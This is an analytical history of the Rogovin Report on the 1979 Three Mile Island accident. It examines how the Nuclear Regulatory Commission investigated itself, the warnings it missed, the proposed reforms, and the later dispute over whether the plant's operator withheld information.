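# The Rogovin Report on Three Mile Island and how regulators judge themselves

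## The accident and the inquiries into it, 1979

The Rogovin Report is a study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had licensed the plant. The NRC itself commissioned the study and supplied most of the staff, but it hired Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer from outside the nuclear field, to direct the work. In January 1980 Rogovin's team delivered *Three Mile Island: A Report to the Commissioners and to the Public*, which judged the NRC unfit to manage reactor safety.

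The case bears on whether an agency can review its own work. The Rogovin Report alone would be weak evidence, but it can be compared with the work of several other groups that investigated the accident the same year, some inside the NRC and one wholly outside it.

### The agency and the accident

The NRC opened in 1975, four years before the accident, and took over the regulatory work of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress had broken up the older agency with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, partly to separate the regulators from the promoters. Five commissioners headed the NRC and decided by majority vote. One office under them issued licenses, and another, the Office of Inspection and Enforcement, inspected plants and investigated when something went wrong. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979),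 known as the Kemeny Commission, counted 72 operating reactors in the country and another 92 with construction permits.

The accident began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 in the plant's second reactor. The turbine shut down, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as it should have but then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps came on automatically. The operators had learned to watch the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the system under pressure, and that level was rising even as the reactor lost water. Fearing that the system would fill completely, they cut back the emergency cooling. No instrument showed them directly that the cooling water was turning to steam, and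 more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The core overheated and was severely damaged. Most of the radiation stayed inside the plant. One estimate that the Kemeny Commission used was 0.7 extra cancer deaths among some two million people living within 50 miles, far too few to detect.

NRC officials added to the confusion of the following days. On Friday 30 March some of them recommended an immediate evacuation because they had misread a burst of radiation. Over the weekend others wrongly believed that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor vessel was about to explode. Nobody could look into the core, and six months later its state was still uncertain. Rogovin's team thought the plant had narrowly escaped a meltdown, but part of the fuel had melted, as the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, now acknowledges in *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile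 Island*.

### The agency's own reviews

The Office of Inspection and Enforcement had inspected Three Mile Island before the accident, and it also ran the NRC's main investigation afterwards. Its director, Victor Stello, presented the results to the commissioners at a public meeting on 2 August 1979, transcribed in the NRC's *Briefing on Results of IE Investigation of TMI Incident* (1979). Fourteen investigators, in two groups of seven, worked out of three trailers at the plant's observation center and held more than 200 interviews. Including administrative support, the investigation took about 3,100 days of staff time over four months.

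Stello first said that the accident was preventable. The team had found faults in equipment, training and analysis, but he thought the basic equipment and written procedures were good enough, and that the core would have escaped serious damage if the operators had followed the procedures. Commissioner John Ahearne asked whether this assumed that the agency now knew enough about what had happened, and Stello said it did. When Commissioner Victor Gilinsky pressed the same point, Stello cited a procedure for falling reactor coolant pressure that the operators had not followed.

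This verdict is weak because the study behind it was narrow. Stello told the commissioners that the team had looked only at the licensee, the company that held the plant's license. The team examined how the company ran the reactor for the first 16 hours, and how it controlled radiation and carried out its emergency plan over the first three days. Stello left designers, vendors and the NRC's own reviewers to other inquiries, so all 35 possible violations that the team listed were the company's. Such a study can establish that operators made mistakes, but not that those mistakes were the main cause, because that would require comparing them with other possible causes that the team didn't examine.

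The Kemeny Commission disputed the conclusion. For more than two hours the operators did not know that they were losing coolant, so they saw no reason to use the loss-of-coolant procedure, and the plant's procedures on the matter were inconsistent and misleading. The commission also noted that the NRC had reversed its orders about the reactor coolant pumps. On 5 April the NRC told operators of reactors of the same make to keep at least two pumps running when emergency injection came on. On 26 July it told them to shut the pumps down. In August NRC investigators listed the Three Mile Island operators' failure to stop the pumps sooner as a possible violation.

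The office's principal inspector for the plant had completed an inspection shortly before the accident by reading company records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment. Another inspector had spent about five months trying to get colleagues to take up an earlier incident at a different plant, where operators had also cut off emergency cooling. That inspector finally reached two of the commissioners a week before the accident. Both matters fell outside the scope of an investigation limited to the licensee.

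The licensing side of the agency took up the more practical question of what to fix. In May 1979 the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which issued the licenses, formed a team of engineers and scientists from several NRC offices. By July the team had produced the NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Status Report and Short-Term Recommendations* (1979), which proposed quick changes for operating plants and for plants still waiting for a license. The NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* followed in October and covered broader subjects, including a safety goal for regulation and the objectives of the staff's own reviews. Stello thought the first batch of changes would make such accidents considerably less likely, and he may well have been right. The Kemeny Commission considered many of the fixes proposed in the reports it had seen by October entirely appropriate, though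 it named none of those reports. It worried that the same organizations would carry out the fixes with the same attitudes as before.

In July Stello also asked the inspection office to examine itself. The NRC's *Report of Special Review Group, Office of Inspection and Enforcement* (1979) came out in December. The reviewers all belonged to the office, several had worked on the response to the accident, and three of the office's senior managers oversaw them. Their findings were more mixed than this arrangement might suggest. They acknowledged that some NRC staff and some engineers at the reactor's manufacturer had seen signs of the problem before the accident, but that nobody had put the signs together. They called the inspection program "ineffective in certain preventive areas," asked for more independent checking of what companies reported, and made many other recommendations, many of them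 reaching beyond their own office. They were gentler about the office's response to the emergency, which they did not find ineffective. They also stated, "with equal candor," that the program was generally "soundly based" and that the office had mostly carried it out adequately.

In the epilogue to their report, Rogovin's team criticized the in-house reviews and cited the "soundly based" judgment as evidence against the inspection office. They left out the next sentence, in which the reviewers said that deficiencies existed and needed correction, and the omission makes the reviewers look more complacent than they were. This was slightly unfair, but most of the criticism still holds. The reviewers, who had spent their careers in the program, had just described it as relying too little on independent verification, lacking clear standards for its own inspectors' qualifications and communicating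 poorly with the rest of the agency. They still judged the program sound in general, and neither the Kemeny Commission nor Rogovin's team agreed.

### The Kemeny Commission

Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed the 12 members of the Kemeny Commission, none of whom answered to the NRC. John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, chaired it. The members included the governor of Arizona, the head of the steelworkers' union, a sociologist, a professor of nuclear engineering and a resident of Middletown, the town near the plant. In six months the commission's staff took more than 150 formal depositions, and the members heard witnesses under oath in public.

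The commission agreed with Stello that the operators had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but did not think that this explained much. The operators had received poor training for emergencies, worked from confusing procedures and faced a badly designed control room. A warning written 13 months earlier by an engineer at the manufacturer had never led to new instructions. The commission concluded that these conditions made an accident like this one eventually inevitable. This particular accident was still preventable, since better actions by the operators on duty that morning would have saved the core, but sooner or later another crew would have made a similar mistake.

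The Rogovin Report found that the 1974 split that created the NRC had not fully worked. Some of the old promotional philosophy survived among senior staff, and one sitting commissioner testified that the agency was still fundamentally geared to nurturing a growing industry. The NRC put most of its effort into issuing licenses. When a safety problem affected many plants, the staff could label it "generic," so that no single plant had to solve it before getting a license. In 1976, while reviewing the Three Mile Island reactor, the NRC's independent committee of safety advisers asked for more analysis of possible accidents. The staff called the matter generic, and the reactor got its operating license two years later with the question unresolved.

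The relief valve is the commission's best example of how the rules worked in practice. Strict review applied only to components classed as "safety-related." The relief valve was not in that class because a second valve behind it, the block valve, could close the line, and the block valve was excluded because the relief valve was in front of it.

The agency also learned little from experience. Companies had to send it a licensee event report after an abnormal event, but the inspection office had no formal system for reviewing these reports and relied on individuals to remember them. In 1978 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticized the NRC for having no systematic way to evaluate operating experience, but the agency had done nothing about it by the time of the accident. The commissioners had largely cut themselves off from licensing and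 from management. The commission found that, with its present organization, staff and attitudes, the NRC was "unable" to provide an acceptable level of safety.

The most important finding for self-assessment, a regulator's review of its own performance, is that people in the NRC knew a good deal about its deficiencies but the agency did little about them, so a lack of inside knowledge was not the main difficulty. The Kemeny Commission found repeated, detailed criticisms of the NRC, from both inside and outside the agency, and very little sign that they had led to significant improvement. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), which compares eight investigations of the accident, similarly reports that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time and had not considered most of them important.

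The commission therefore wanted to replace the five-member body with a single administrator from outside the agency, who would have the power to reorganize it and bring in new people. It also proposed a standing oversight committee of up to 15 members, with its own staff, to monitor the performance of the agency and the industry and report to the President and Congress at least once a year.

### The Special Inquiry Group

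Rogovin's inquiry fell somewhere between these two kinds. The commissioners discussed how to structure an investigation on 6 and 9 April 1979, less than two weeks after the accident, according to an NRC memo on the release of meeting transcripts. They did not agree until June. One commissioner, Richard Kennedy, later called the delay unconscionable but defended the reason for it, which was that they wanted the public to see the review as impartial.

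The commissioners settled on a contract, dated 13 June 1979, with Rogovin's law firm. The firm had not worked on nuclear matters before, so it had no clients in the industry and no earlier positions to defend, and the contract promised it full independence. Rogovin then assembled a team of about 70 people, the Special Inquiry Group. They took about 270 depositions under oath, including one from each of the five commissioners, who were in effect the firm's clients. Sworn depositions are a stronger tool than the interviews the enforcement investigation relied on, and the group used them to question the agency's leaders as well as the company.

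The lawyers' ignorance of nuclear engineering was both a safeguard and a danger. If only NRC staff explained reactors to them, the staff's assumptions would pass into the report unnoticed. The group therefore brought in 21 outside consultants with differing views, partly so that the staff would not "capture" it. The word usually describes a regulator that has come to serve the industry it regulates. The investigators faced much the same risk because they too relied on information from the agency they were investigating.

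That worry was reasonable, because NRC employees made up most of the group and led all six of its task groups, including the one that examined the NRC's own response to the emergency. The technical coordinator, Robert Budnitz, was an NRC official who had briefed the commissioners on the hydrogen bubble during the accident. The bubble scare was one of the agency's worst errors that week. On some questions, then, NRC employees were judging their colleagues, and Budnitz was helping direct an inquiry that covered events in which he had taken part, though none of this shows that anyone slanted a finding.

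The inquiry had practical reasons to borrow NRC staff. Few people outside the NRC and the industry understood how the agency licensed and inspected plants, and recruits from the industry would also have had a conflict of interest. But the loans were temporary, and according to Ahearne, most of the technical staff were returning to their other work by early January 1980. Throughout the inquiry they had been evaluating an organization in which they expected to have careers, and the contract guaranteeing the law firm's independence did not change that.

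Accounts differed on whether the group was internal to the NRC or independent of it. Stello called it "your internal study group" when he briefed the commissioners in August, and the Kemeny Commission listed it as the NRC's "self-investigation." In a later overview of the accident, the NRC described the group as independent. Each label is partly right, because the group had an outside director but mostly NRC staff.

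### The meeting of 4 January 1980

The commissioners' idea of independence was tested just before publication, when four of the five met for 40 minutes on 4 January 1980 to settle how early they should see the report. The NRC's transcript, *Discussion of Receipt and Release of Special Inquiry Report* (1980), records the argument in full. Ahearne was by then chairman, and Peter Bradford was absent. The first volume, about 300 pages of findings and recommendations, was due at the printer the following week, but the second, some 3,000 pages of supporting analysis, was running late.

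Gilinsky would have liked to read the report before it was printed to check whether its coverage was complete, though he said he did not want to change its conclusions. For example, he wanted it to address who had known what on the first day about the core temperature readings and the hydrogen explosion, and how that information had traveled. He thought the Kemeny Commission had neglected this question, which came up again in a later dispute over whether the company had withheld information. He also complained that the commissioners had tried so hard to avoid any appearance of influence that they had repeatedly deprived themselves of information they needed in order to act, and the Kemeny Commission had criticized them for this.

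Ahearne answered that the commissioners had taken great pains to set up an independent inquiry, that independence "has both joys and pains," and that they could fill any gaps in the report afterwards. His argument seems the better one on this narrow point, because a client's request to cover a topic more fully is hard to tell apart from pressure, even when the client means well. A follow-up study after publication would get the same facts without raising doubts about the inquiry's independence.

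Gilinsky had seen that the others would not agree, so he asked only for a copy once the text was final and on its way to the printer. That would have given the commissioners about a week with a document that nobody was going to change. The objections to this request were weaker. Ahearne said that documents leaked easily from the agency, and Gilinsky was astounded that the commissioners did not trust their own offices. Kennedy thought it would be a grave mistake for the commissioners to depart now from their policy of staying out of the review. Joseph Hendrie, who had been chairman during the accident, saw some merit in Gilinsky's case but sided with the chairman because a vote for Gilinsky would have produced a two-two tie.

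The motion lost three to one. Ahearne reported that Bradford would have favored getting the report early. Kennedy and Hendrie then backed 48 hours' notice, which Ahearne had already called appropriate, and the meeting moved on without a formal count.

Gilinsky asked only then whether there was already an agreement with Rogovin. There was, and Leonard Bickwit, the NRC's lawyer, said the understanding was 24 hours. Bickwit dated it to about a month earlier, a colleague thought it was from June, and Kennedy and Ahearne remembered it from the early discussions. It was not in the contract, nobody could say who had proposed it, and Gilinsky did not remember hearing of it. This was a loose way to set one of the terms of an inquiry whose standing depended so heavily on its independence from the commissioners.

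The commissioners were less reluctant to overrule Rogovin's team on the second volume. Bickwit warned that the draft was in poor shape, with footnotes out of order and diagrams in the wrong places, and that the team preferred not to release it yet. But all four commissioners wanted it released alongside the first volume, even as a photocopied draft, since readers would otherwise have the conclusions without the evidence. Hendrie suggested sending copies to the public document room and the congressional committees that oversaw the agency. When Bickwit repeated the team's preference for the record, Hendrie replied that he had "a pretty clear reading up here."

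## What the report found wrong with the regulator, January 1980

The first volume of the Rogovin Report came out later that month. Its central finding was that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were problems of management, not hardware, and that the NRC was "incapable, in its present configuration," of running an adequate safety program. Rogovin's team described the agency as "not so much badly managed as it is not managed at all." The Kemeny Commission had reached a similar verdict in October. NRC employees had largely staffed Rogovin's inquiry, so its verdict was hard to dismiss as outsiders' ignorance of the agency.

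The Rogovin Report found that the NRC had no reliable way of noticing problems, and treated this as more serious than bad valves and poor instruments. The NRC could order better equipment, and had already begun to, but such orders do much less good when an agency cannot reliably notice the next problem. The report's main evidence for this weakness was a series of warnings, going back to 1971, about the mistake the operators made at Three Mile Island.

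### The missed warnings

The team told this history in a chapter on "precursor events." Denton (1980), the director of the NRC's licensing office, sent draft excerpts from it to a Michigan man who had asked the agency about earlier accidents. The investigators wanted to know whether anyone had known anything useful beforehand, whether the industry and the NRC had evaluated that knowledge and passed it on, and whether anyone had used it. They first meant to examine every possible precursor, but decided that the minor ones weren't worth the resources. They called the rest a representative sample, which was a slight overstatement. The sample can show how particular warnings got lost, but not how often the NRC missed warnings, because it leaves out the ones the agency caught.

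Most of them concerned the pressurizer. The water level in this tank is a good guide to how full the whole cooling system is only while the water elsewhere stays liquid. If steam escapes through a valve at the top of the tank, the pressure falls and water in the rest of the system starts to boil. The new steam pushes water up into the pressurizer, which is why the level at Three Mile Island rose as the reactor lost water. In 1971 H. Dopchie wrote from Belgium to the Atomic Energy Commission about a problem with the pressurizer level after this kind of leak in Westinghouse reactors.

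It happened three years later, on 20 August 1974, at a Westinghouse reactor in Beznau, Switzerland. The reactor was running at full power when one of its two turbines shut down. Two relief valves opened and one stuck open. Steam formed in the hot pipe leading out of the reactor, and the pressurizer level rose off the top of the scale. Within two or three minutes the operators worked out that the valve was open and shut off the line. The steam then collapsed and the level dropped fast, to about 5 percent some 12 minutes into the incident. Rogovin's team found no indication of how the operators had identified the problem so quickly.

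The incident at Beznau was easy to overlook because it ended well. US reporting rules also did not apply to a Swiss utility, so the incident never entered the system of licensee event reports that US regulators used to collect such cases.

The next case occurred on 24 September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant designed, like Three Mile Island, by Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level rose and the operators cut off the emergency cooling, as the crew at Three Mile Island would do 18 months later. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes and closed the line. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, so the core had little heat to remove and was not damaged.

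Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox saw how much worse it could have been. Joseph Kelly wrote to colleagues on 1 November 1977, and Bert Dunn, who worked on emergency cooling, followed on 9 February 1978. Both wanted the company to change its guidance on when operators should stop the high-pressure injection pumps, which supply the emergency cooling. Others at the company worried that leaving the pumps on might overfill the system. Departments were still passing the question between them when the accident happened. The company did not send the memos to the NRC.

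Carl Michelson found the same problem by analysis. He was an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company that had ordered reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, and he had long worried about very small leaks in that design. He raised the matter with his superiors in 1977, and the Authority sent his study, one of the best analyses of the problem, to Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978. Michelson also advised the NRC's independent committee of safety experts, and in the fall of 1977 he gave a handwritten copy of the study to one of its members, his close friend Jesse Ebersole. Ebersole was preparing questions about Pebble Springs, a plant that a utility hoped to build in Oregon, and he used it for a question about how operators would interpret the pressurizer level during a leak.

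The NRC came closest to acting in January 1978. Sanford Israel, a reviewer in the licensing office, wrote a note prompted by Davis-Besse, Michelson's study and Ebersole's questions. His branch chief, Thomas Novak, signed it on 10 January. Israel had connected several of the warning signs 14 months before the accident, although the inspection office's own reviewers later wrote that nobody had. He urged the NRC's reviewers to make sure that operators of future plants had adequate information about when to stop the emergency pumps. The note went into the files and did not help the operators of plants that were already running. The second reactor at Three Mile Island received its operating license in February 1978.

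On March 20, 1978, the Rancho Seco plant in California lost power to some of its instruments, and Babcock & Wilcox wrote to its site managers about what operators should do in such a case. The letter said that pressurizer level and system pressure showed that the system was full, which is true only while the pressure is high enough to keep the water from boiling. The company sent the letter to every site except Three Mile Island, though it probably would not have helped there. On March 29, the relief valve at Three Mile Island opened after a loss of control power, and a regional inspector reported this to headquarters. The plant's owner responded by adding the control-room light that misled the operators a year later.

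James Creswell was the inspector who spent five months trying to interest his colleagues in Davis-Besse. He submitted six concerns on 8 January 1979 for the NRC's licensing judges to review, and in March he took some of the concerns to Bradford and Ahearne in person.

The warnings went to different people in different organizations, among many other papers, and some reached nobody at the NRC. It would be unfair to blame individual readers for missing a pattern that is clearer in hindsight. The agency doesn't have the same excuse, because only the NRC was well placed to compare reports from different plants.

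According to the excerpts that Denton enclosed, Rogovin's team thought the warnings had been harder to recognize because the NRC and the industry assessed incidents almost entirely as hardware problems. It found that neither the agency nor the manufacturers systematically reviewed the emergency procedures that operators actually used. Designers asked whether a valve or pump would work when needed, since equipment is more likely to fail to act than to act for no reason, and they assumed the same of people. But operators in an emergency look for something to do and can be persistent and inventive about doing it, so the designers should have worried about operators acting when they ought to have left the system alone.

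This explains well why the crew at Three Mile Island cut back the cooling, but it is weaker on the other half of their mistake, which was failing to close off the leaking line.

### Why the warnings went no further

Companies sent the NRC between 2,000 and 3,000 licensee event reports a year, and no group in the agency had the job of sorting them by importance. A report about a stuck relief valve and confused operators arrived mixed in with reports of trivial faults. A small office could have read them all, since they came in at roughly 8 to 12 per working day. The Atomic Energy Commission had created a unit to evaluate operating experience in 1972, but it was gone by the end of 1975, the year the NRC opened. The NRC did not resume this work when the GAO criticized it in 1978.

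The staff put most of their effort into reviewing designs. This made some sense while the industry was ordering many reactors, and companies that needed licenses had every reason to answer the agency's questions. But plants already running got less attention than they needed. Israel's note is a good example, since he worked in design review and his advice went to other reviewers for use on future plants.

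The agency's structure made this hard to correct. Under five commissioners with equal votes, five office directors ran licensing, inspection, research, standards and nuclear materials with considerable independence. The executive director for operations had little real power over the office directors. A warning from the licensing office that mattered to the inspection office therefore depended on goodwill between the two, or on the commissioners, who mostly kept out of management.

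The report also found that dissent at the NRC led to "career paralysis." This is hard to prove, because a manager can discourage a dissenter by passing them over for promotion and can always give another reason. Creswell's long campaign shows how much persistence a dissenter needed, though it doesn't show that anyone punished him. The finding is more credible because NRC employees helped produce it when many of them were about to return to their old jobs.

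### No quality assurance for the staff

The NRC required every company building or running a reactor to have a quality assurance program. The people who checked the work had to have enough authority and independence to report problems without worrying about cost or schedule. Rogovin's team found that the NRC had no such program for its own staff. Nobody outside the chain of command routinely checked whether a license reviewer had asked the right questions, or whether an inspector who signed off on a plant had looked at any of its equipment.

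The team concluded that pressure for reform had to come from outside the staff. The record supports this fairly well, since earlier criticism had changed little. Some of the sharpest criticism came from staff members such as Israel and Creswell, but nobody whose job was to check the work could make the offices respond.

The NRC demanded quality assurance programs from companies, oversaw them, and could withhold a license. The companies' own employees did most of the quality assurance work and reported separately from the people they checked, so the same evidence could also be taken as an argument for a strong internal checker. But no outside body had equivalent power over the NRC's staff, who could set aside the safety advisers' requests for more analysis and the GAO's published criticism. That gap makes the case for an outside body stronger than the comparison with industry would by itself.

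### A single administrator

Like the Kemeny Commission, Rogovin's team wanted to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator. The agency needed someone who could set priorities for all of it, make the office directors work together and take the blame if they didn't. A group that decides by majority vote is poorly suited to this, as the commissioners' meeting of 4 January had shown in a small way.

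Rogovin's team preferred a single administrator to a five-member commission, essentially because the agency needed management more than it needed debate at the top. The team considered the usual defense of a commission, which is that members with different backgrounds notice things one person would miss, and that a single administrator might be too friendly or too hostile to the industry, with no equal to object. But the five commissioners had not produced a system for reading event reports. The team also proposed a new independent board, which would expose the administrator to outside criticism.

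This argument is persuasive about the NRC as it stood in 1979, but even then it had helped to have several commissioners with different views. When Stello blamed the operators in August, Gilinsky and Ahearne questioned his reasoning in public. When Creswell's superiors did not act on his concerns, he could turn to any of five commissioners, and he found two who would listen. Under a single administrator he would have had one chance, and an administrator who trusted the office directors might well have sent him back to them.

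### The Nuclear Safety Board

The proposed Nuclear Safety Board would have been independent of the NRC staff, and would have investigated accidents and checked the quality of the staff's work. It was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents but does not write or enforce the rules. If the Federal Aviation Administration has approved a bad design, NTSB investigators can report it without condemning their own decision. The NRC had no such board in 1979, and the commissioners took until June to set up an alternative to the inspection office's investigation, while a standing board could have started work on the first day.

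An important difference between the two boards would have been that transport accidents are common enough to keep investigators busy, while serious reactor accidents are rare. A board that only investigated those accidents would have little to do and would learn its lessons too late. The second function, checking the staff's routine work, avoids this problem and would also supply the quality assurance that the NRC lacked. Its drawback, which the team's chosen model mostly avoids, is that a board that spends years checking license reviews may have to investigate an accident at a plant whose review it had found satisfactory. It would then be judging itself, much as the inspection office had.

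### Complacency and capture

The Rogovin Report mainly accused the NRC of complacency in its outlook. It said the agency and the industry both believed that existing safeguards were enough and that a serious accident was not "credible," the industry's word for an event worth planning for. Complacency differs from regulatory capture in that the regulator lets a doubtful plant run because it sincerely thinks the plant is safe, not because the owner wants it to.

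Complacency and capture can be hard to tell apart from outside, but the missed warnings help somewhat. Telling operators to leave the emergency pumps on would have cost the industry very little, and the companies had a great deal to lose from a ruined reactor. A regulator that served the industry's interests would have had every reason to pass the warning on, so complacency explains the agency's silence much better than capture does. The evidence on licensing is more mixed, because the habit of calling a problem "generic" let companies get their licenses on time. The testimony that the agency was geared to nurturing the industry also comes close to an accusation of capture. Both were probably at work, and a staff that wanted the industry to succeed would have found it easier to believe that the plants were safe.

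Rogovin's team mainly used the language of capture for two other risks. One was that the NRC's staff might capture the inquiry itself. The other was that resident inspectors, whom the NRC stationed full time at a single plant, might gradually adopt the company's view. Moving inspectors between plants helps with that problem but does much less about complacency, because a new inspector from the same agency is likely to have the same assumptions.

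The team did not think everything had failed, because the containment building had kept most of the radiation in. It estimated that the fuel would have begun to melt down within another 30 to 60 minutes if the line had stayed open, but even then the building would probably have held. The team also rejected a moratorium on operating reactors. This fits a little awkwardly with its finding that the NRC could not run an adequate safety program, since some 70 reactors would keep running under the NRC. The position makes sense if the hardware was mostly sound and reform came soon. The team warned that similar accidents were likely without fundamental changes.

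## What became of the findings, 1980 to 2026

Rogovin's team criticized the NRC harshly but was more cautious about Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant. It found no proof that the company's managers had willfully withheld information from state and federal officials on the day of the accident. The question was still in dispute three years after the accident, when Stello (1982) defended a similar conclusion in *Commissioner Gilinsky's Separate Remarks Attached to the March 2, 1982 Letter*. By then his office had investigated the question again and the staff of a House committee had written a rival report.

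The answer mattered because the company wanted to restart the plant's other reactor. The NRC depends on companies to report their own problems, so if managers had hidden the state of the damaged core, they would be a poor choice to run the other reactor.

### The order to investigate again

Morris Udall, the Arizona congressman who chaired the House Interior Committee, thought Rogovin's work on this question was incomplete. The commissioners extended the inquiry to examine his concerns, as Nunzio Palladino, a later NRC chairman, reminded him. Rogovin and his deputy, George Frampton, sent Ahearne a memo on 4 March 1980. On 21 March, Ahearne issued a memo that started a new investigation by the Office of Inspection and Enforcement. An NRC reply to a records request confirms that date.

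This was an odd choice, because the same office had run the first investigation under the same director, and some of its inspectors had been at the plant on the day of the accident. Stello seems to have recognized the problem. In an NRC memo of 1 April, he told Norman Moseley, who was to lead the work, to set aside the office's earlier conclusions and start with an open mind. Moseley's group was to settle three matters that the office had left unresolved in 1979.

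An engineer at the plant had used a reading from inside the reactor building to predict radiation of at least 10 roentgens an hour at Goldsboro, across the river. When the company reached the NRC's regional office by telephone at about 7:50 a.m., it did not mention this estimate. The estimate was far too high. At about 8:30, a survey team in Goldsboro measured less than a ten-thousandth of the predicted level.

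Another was the temperature of the core. Some instruments just above the fuel had shown more than 2,000°F, and the pipes leading out of the reactor had reached about 800°F. Water cannot stay liquid above about 705°F at any pressure, so the pipes must have contained steam, and only steam was cooling part of the fuel.

The last was a jump in pressure inside the reactor building at 1:50 p.m., when hydrogen from the overheated core exploded. Some people in the control room took it for an electrical or instrument fault, but others later testified that they had understood it.

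Stello wanted the report by 6 June 1980, but it took until January 1981. In September 1980 a Senate subcommittee that had just finished its own investigation sent the NRC questions it had lacked the time and resources to pursue, about what key company staff had known. Ahearne added these questions to the enforcement office's work.

### "Knowingly" and "willfully"

The result was the NRC's *Investigation into Information Flow During the Accident at Three Mile Island* (NUREG-0760). Moseley's group concluded that the company had not intentionally withheld information from the state or the NRC. On 27 January 1981 Stello nevertheless cited the company for failing to gather, evaluate and pass on information. He also cited it for not reporting the core temperatures, the pressure jump, the state of the relief valve and doubts about whether the core was being cooled. He classed the second failure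 as a lesser infraction because it followed from the first, and proposed no further fine because of the legal limits in force at the time of the accident.

Three days later, Udall (1981) wrote to Ahearne that the investigation did not adequately support its conclusions about withholding and truthfulness. In March, his staff concluded in the House Interior Committee's *Reporting of information concerning the accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the managers had given officials a misleading picture of how serious the accident was.

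Stello said he agreed with the House report, but he understood its conclusions differently from the committee staff. According to Myers (1982), who had worked on the report for the committee, the staff removed the word "intent" from the draft, partly to leave less to argue about, but still meant that the managers had intentionally withheld information. Stello accepted the conclusions only after that change, and he took them to mean that the managers had not done so intentionally.

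The commissioners questioned Stello about this on 21 December 1981. He said he thought the managers were aware that they weren't conveying how serious the accident was. Gilinsky suggested that they had made it sound less severe, and more under control, than they believed it was. Stello replied that his own report had concluded exactly that, but he still would not call it intentional. Gilinsky called this an "Alice-in-Wonderland" use of words. Stello answered that the odd usage was Gilinsky's doing, because Gilinsky had asked him to leave intent out of the discussion. He added that his view hadn't changed since the report came out.

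Stello explained it badly, but there is a real distinction between two reasons a manager might knowingly leave something out in an emergency. He may do so because he is busy, doubts his instruments, or expects better information soon, or he may do so to make the governor's office think things are going well. Ahearne thought that only the second counted, and that the investigators had not found it. Myers thought that anyone who must report fully, knows a fact is relevant and doesn't report it has decided to withhold it. The plant's emergency plan required managers to give the authorities the most complete information possible, so Myers was right about whether the company broke the rules, and Stello had cited the company for breaking them, but whether it was honest is harder to judge.

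The evidence on what the managers understood is mixed. Joseph Chwastyk, a shift supervisor, recalled using the signs of the hydrogen explosion to persuade the station manager, Gary Miller, to change how the crew was trying to control the reactor. If Chwastyk's recollection is right, Miller had good reason to think the core was in trouble shortly before he went to brief the lieutenant governor that afternoon. Stello thought the managers left for that meeting believing they were close to a stable way of cooling the core. Myers objected that in that same hour they were abandoning a method that had failed for one they could only hope would work.

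But many people who were not hiding anything also failed to understand what had happened. Hendrie, then the NRC's chairman, told Congress the day after the accident that perhaps 1 percent of the fuel might have cracked cladding. When the House Interior Committee (1981) heard from the NRC's independent safety advisers that February, Milton Plesset found it incredible that the managers had seen such temperatures without grasping what they meant. His colleague Carson Mark was more inclined to think they had missed the obvious. He pointed out that NRC staff could also have noticed the hydrogen explosion, and he saw no evidence that they had.

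Rogovin's cautious conclusion fits the evidence best. Moseley's group went too far when it stated that nobody had withheld information on purpose, because a lack of proof of deception does not show that the company was honest. The House staff also went further than the evidence allowed, if Myers interpreted them correctly.

Bradford thought the House staff were probably right, but he did not want to pursue individual managers. He wrote that the investigative work was too weak to support a case and that the NRC's investigators and enforcers had "no heart for it." He feared that losing a case would look like approval. Ahearne, by contrast, praised the investigators and enforcers for resisting pressure to say something they did not believe.

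### David Gamble's testimony

David Gamble was in a good position to judge the investigation because he had worked on both the enforcement office's first inquiry and Rogovin's. He joined Moseley's group from the Office of Inspector and Auditor, the NRC's internal watchdog, to handle any criminal questions, and left the agency in 1982. Gamble (1984), in *Testimony of David H. Gamble*, described the investigation on behalf of Three Mile Island Alert, a citizens' group that opposed the restart.

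His main complaint was about the interviews. Moseley and two headquarters colleagues wrote the questions in advance. One person was to ask them, and anyone with a follow-up question had to wait until the end and get Moseley's permission. Gamble refused to work this way. He also learned by chance that NRC officials had promised lawyers for Babcock & Wilcox, without telling the interviewers, that the company's employees would not have to answer questions on certain subjects. Peter Baci, a trained investigator who had questioned the restriction along with Gamble, was not invited back, and inspectors and managers did the rest of the work.

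Gamble also objected that two members of the group had drafted their sections before interviewing anyone. Moseley had asked for drafts by 25 April, less than four weeks after the work began. The objection is less damning than it sounds, because Stello had told the group to rely on existing testimony as far as practical, and a draft based on old transcripts can show an investigator what to ask next. One early draft, on the radiation estimate, was fairly tough on the company. Its author thought the rules had required the company to report the estimate immediately. He also found that, contrary to what Miller and another manager had said, a police helicopter had not carried a survey team to Goldsboro early that morning. The helicopter arrived at 8:35, after a team in a car had already reported from the town.

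The control over questions did more harm, because an early draft is safe only if later interviews can overturn it, and Moseley's procedure made that less likely.

Gamble's most serious charge was that the group had avoided addressing the NRC's own failures. He testified that before the commissioners met to review the draft in January 1981, the staff discussed leaving out details that might prompt questions about NRC employees. A memo he wrote that month supports him in part. In it, he noted that Moseley's group had blamed both the company and the NRC for poor communication systems, but had blamed individuals only at the company. He also thought the group had treated one witness unfairly. Karl Plumlee, an NRC inspector, believed that his branch chief had mentioned hydrogen at a briefing on the day of the accident. If Plumlee was right, some of the NRC's regional managers had known about the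 hydrogen and had not made sure that headquarters understood.

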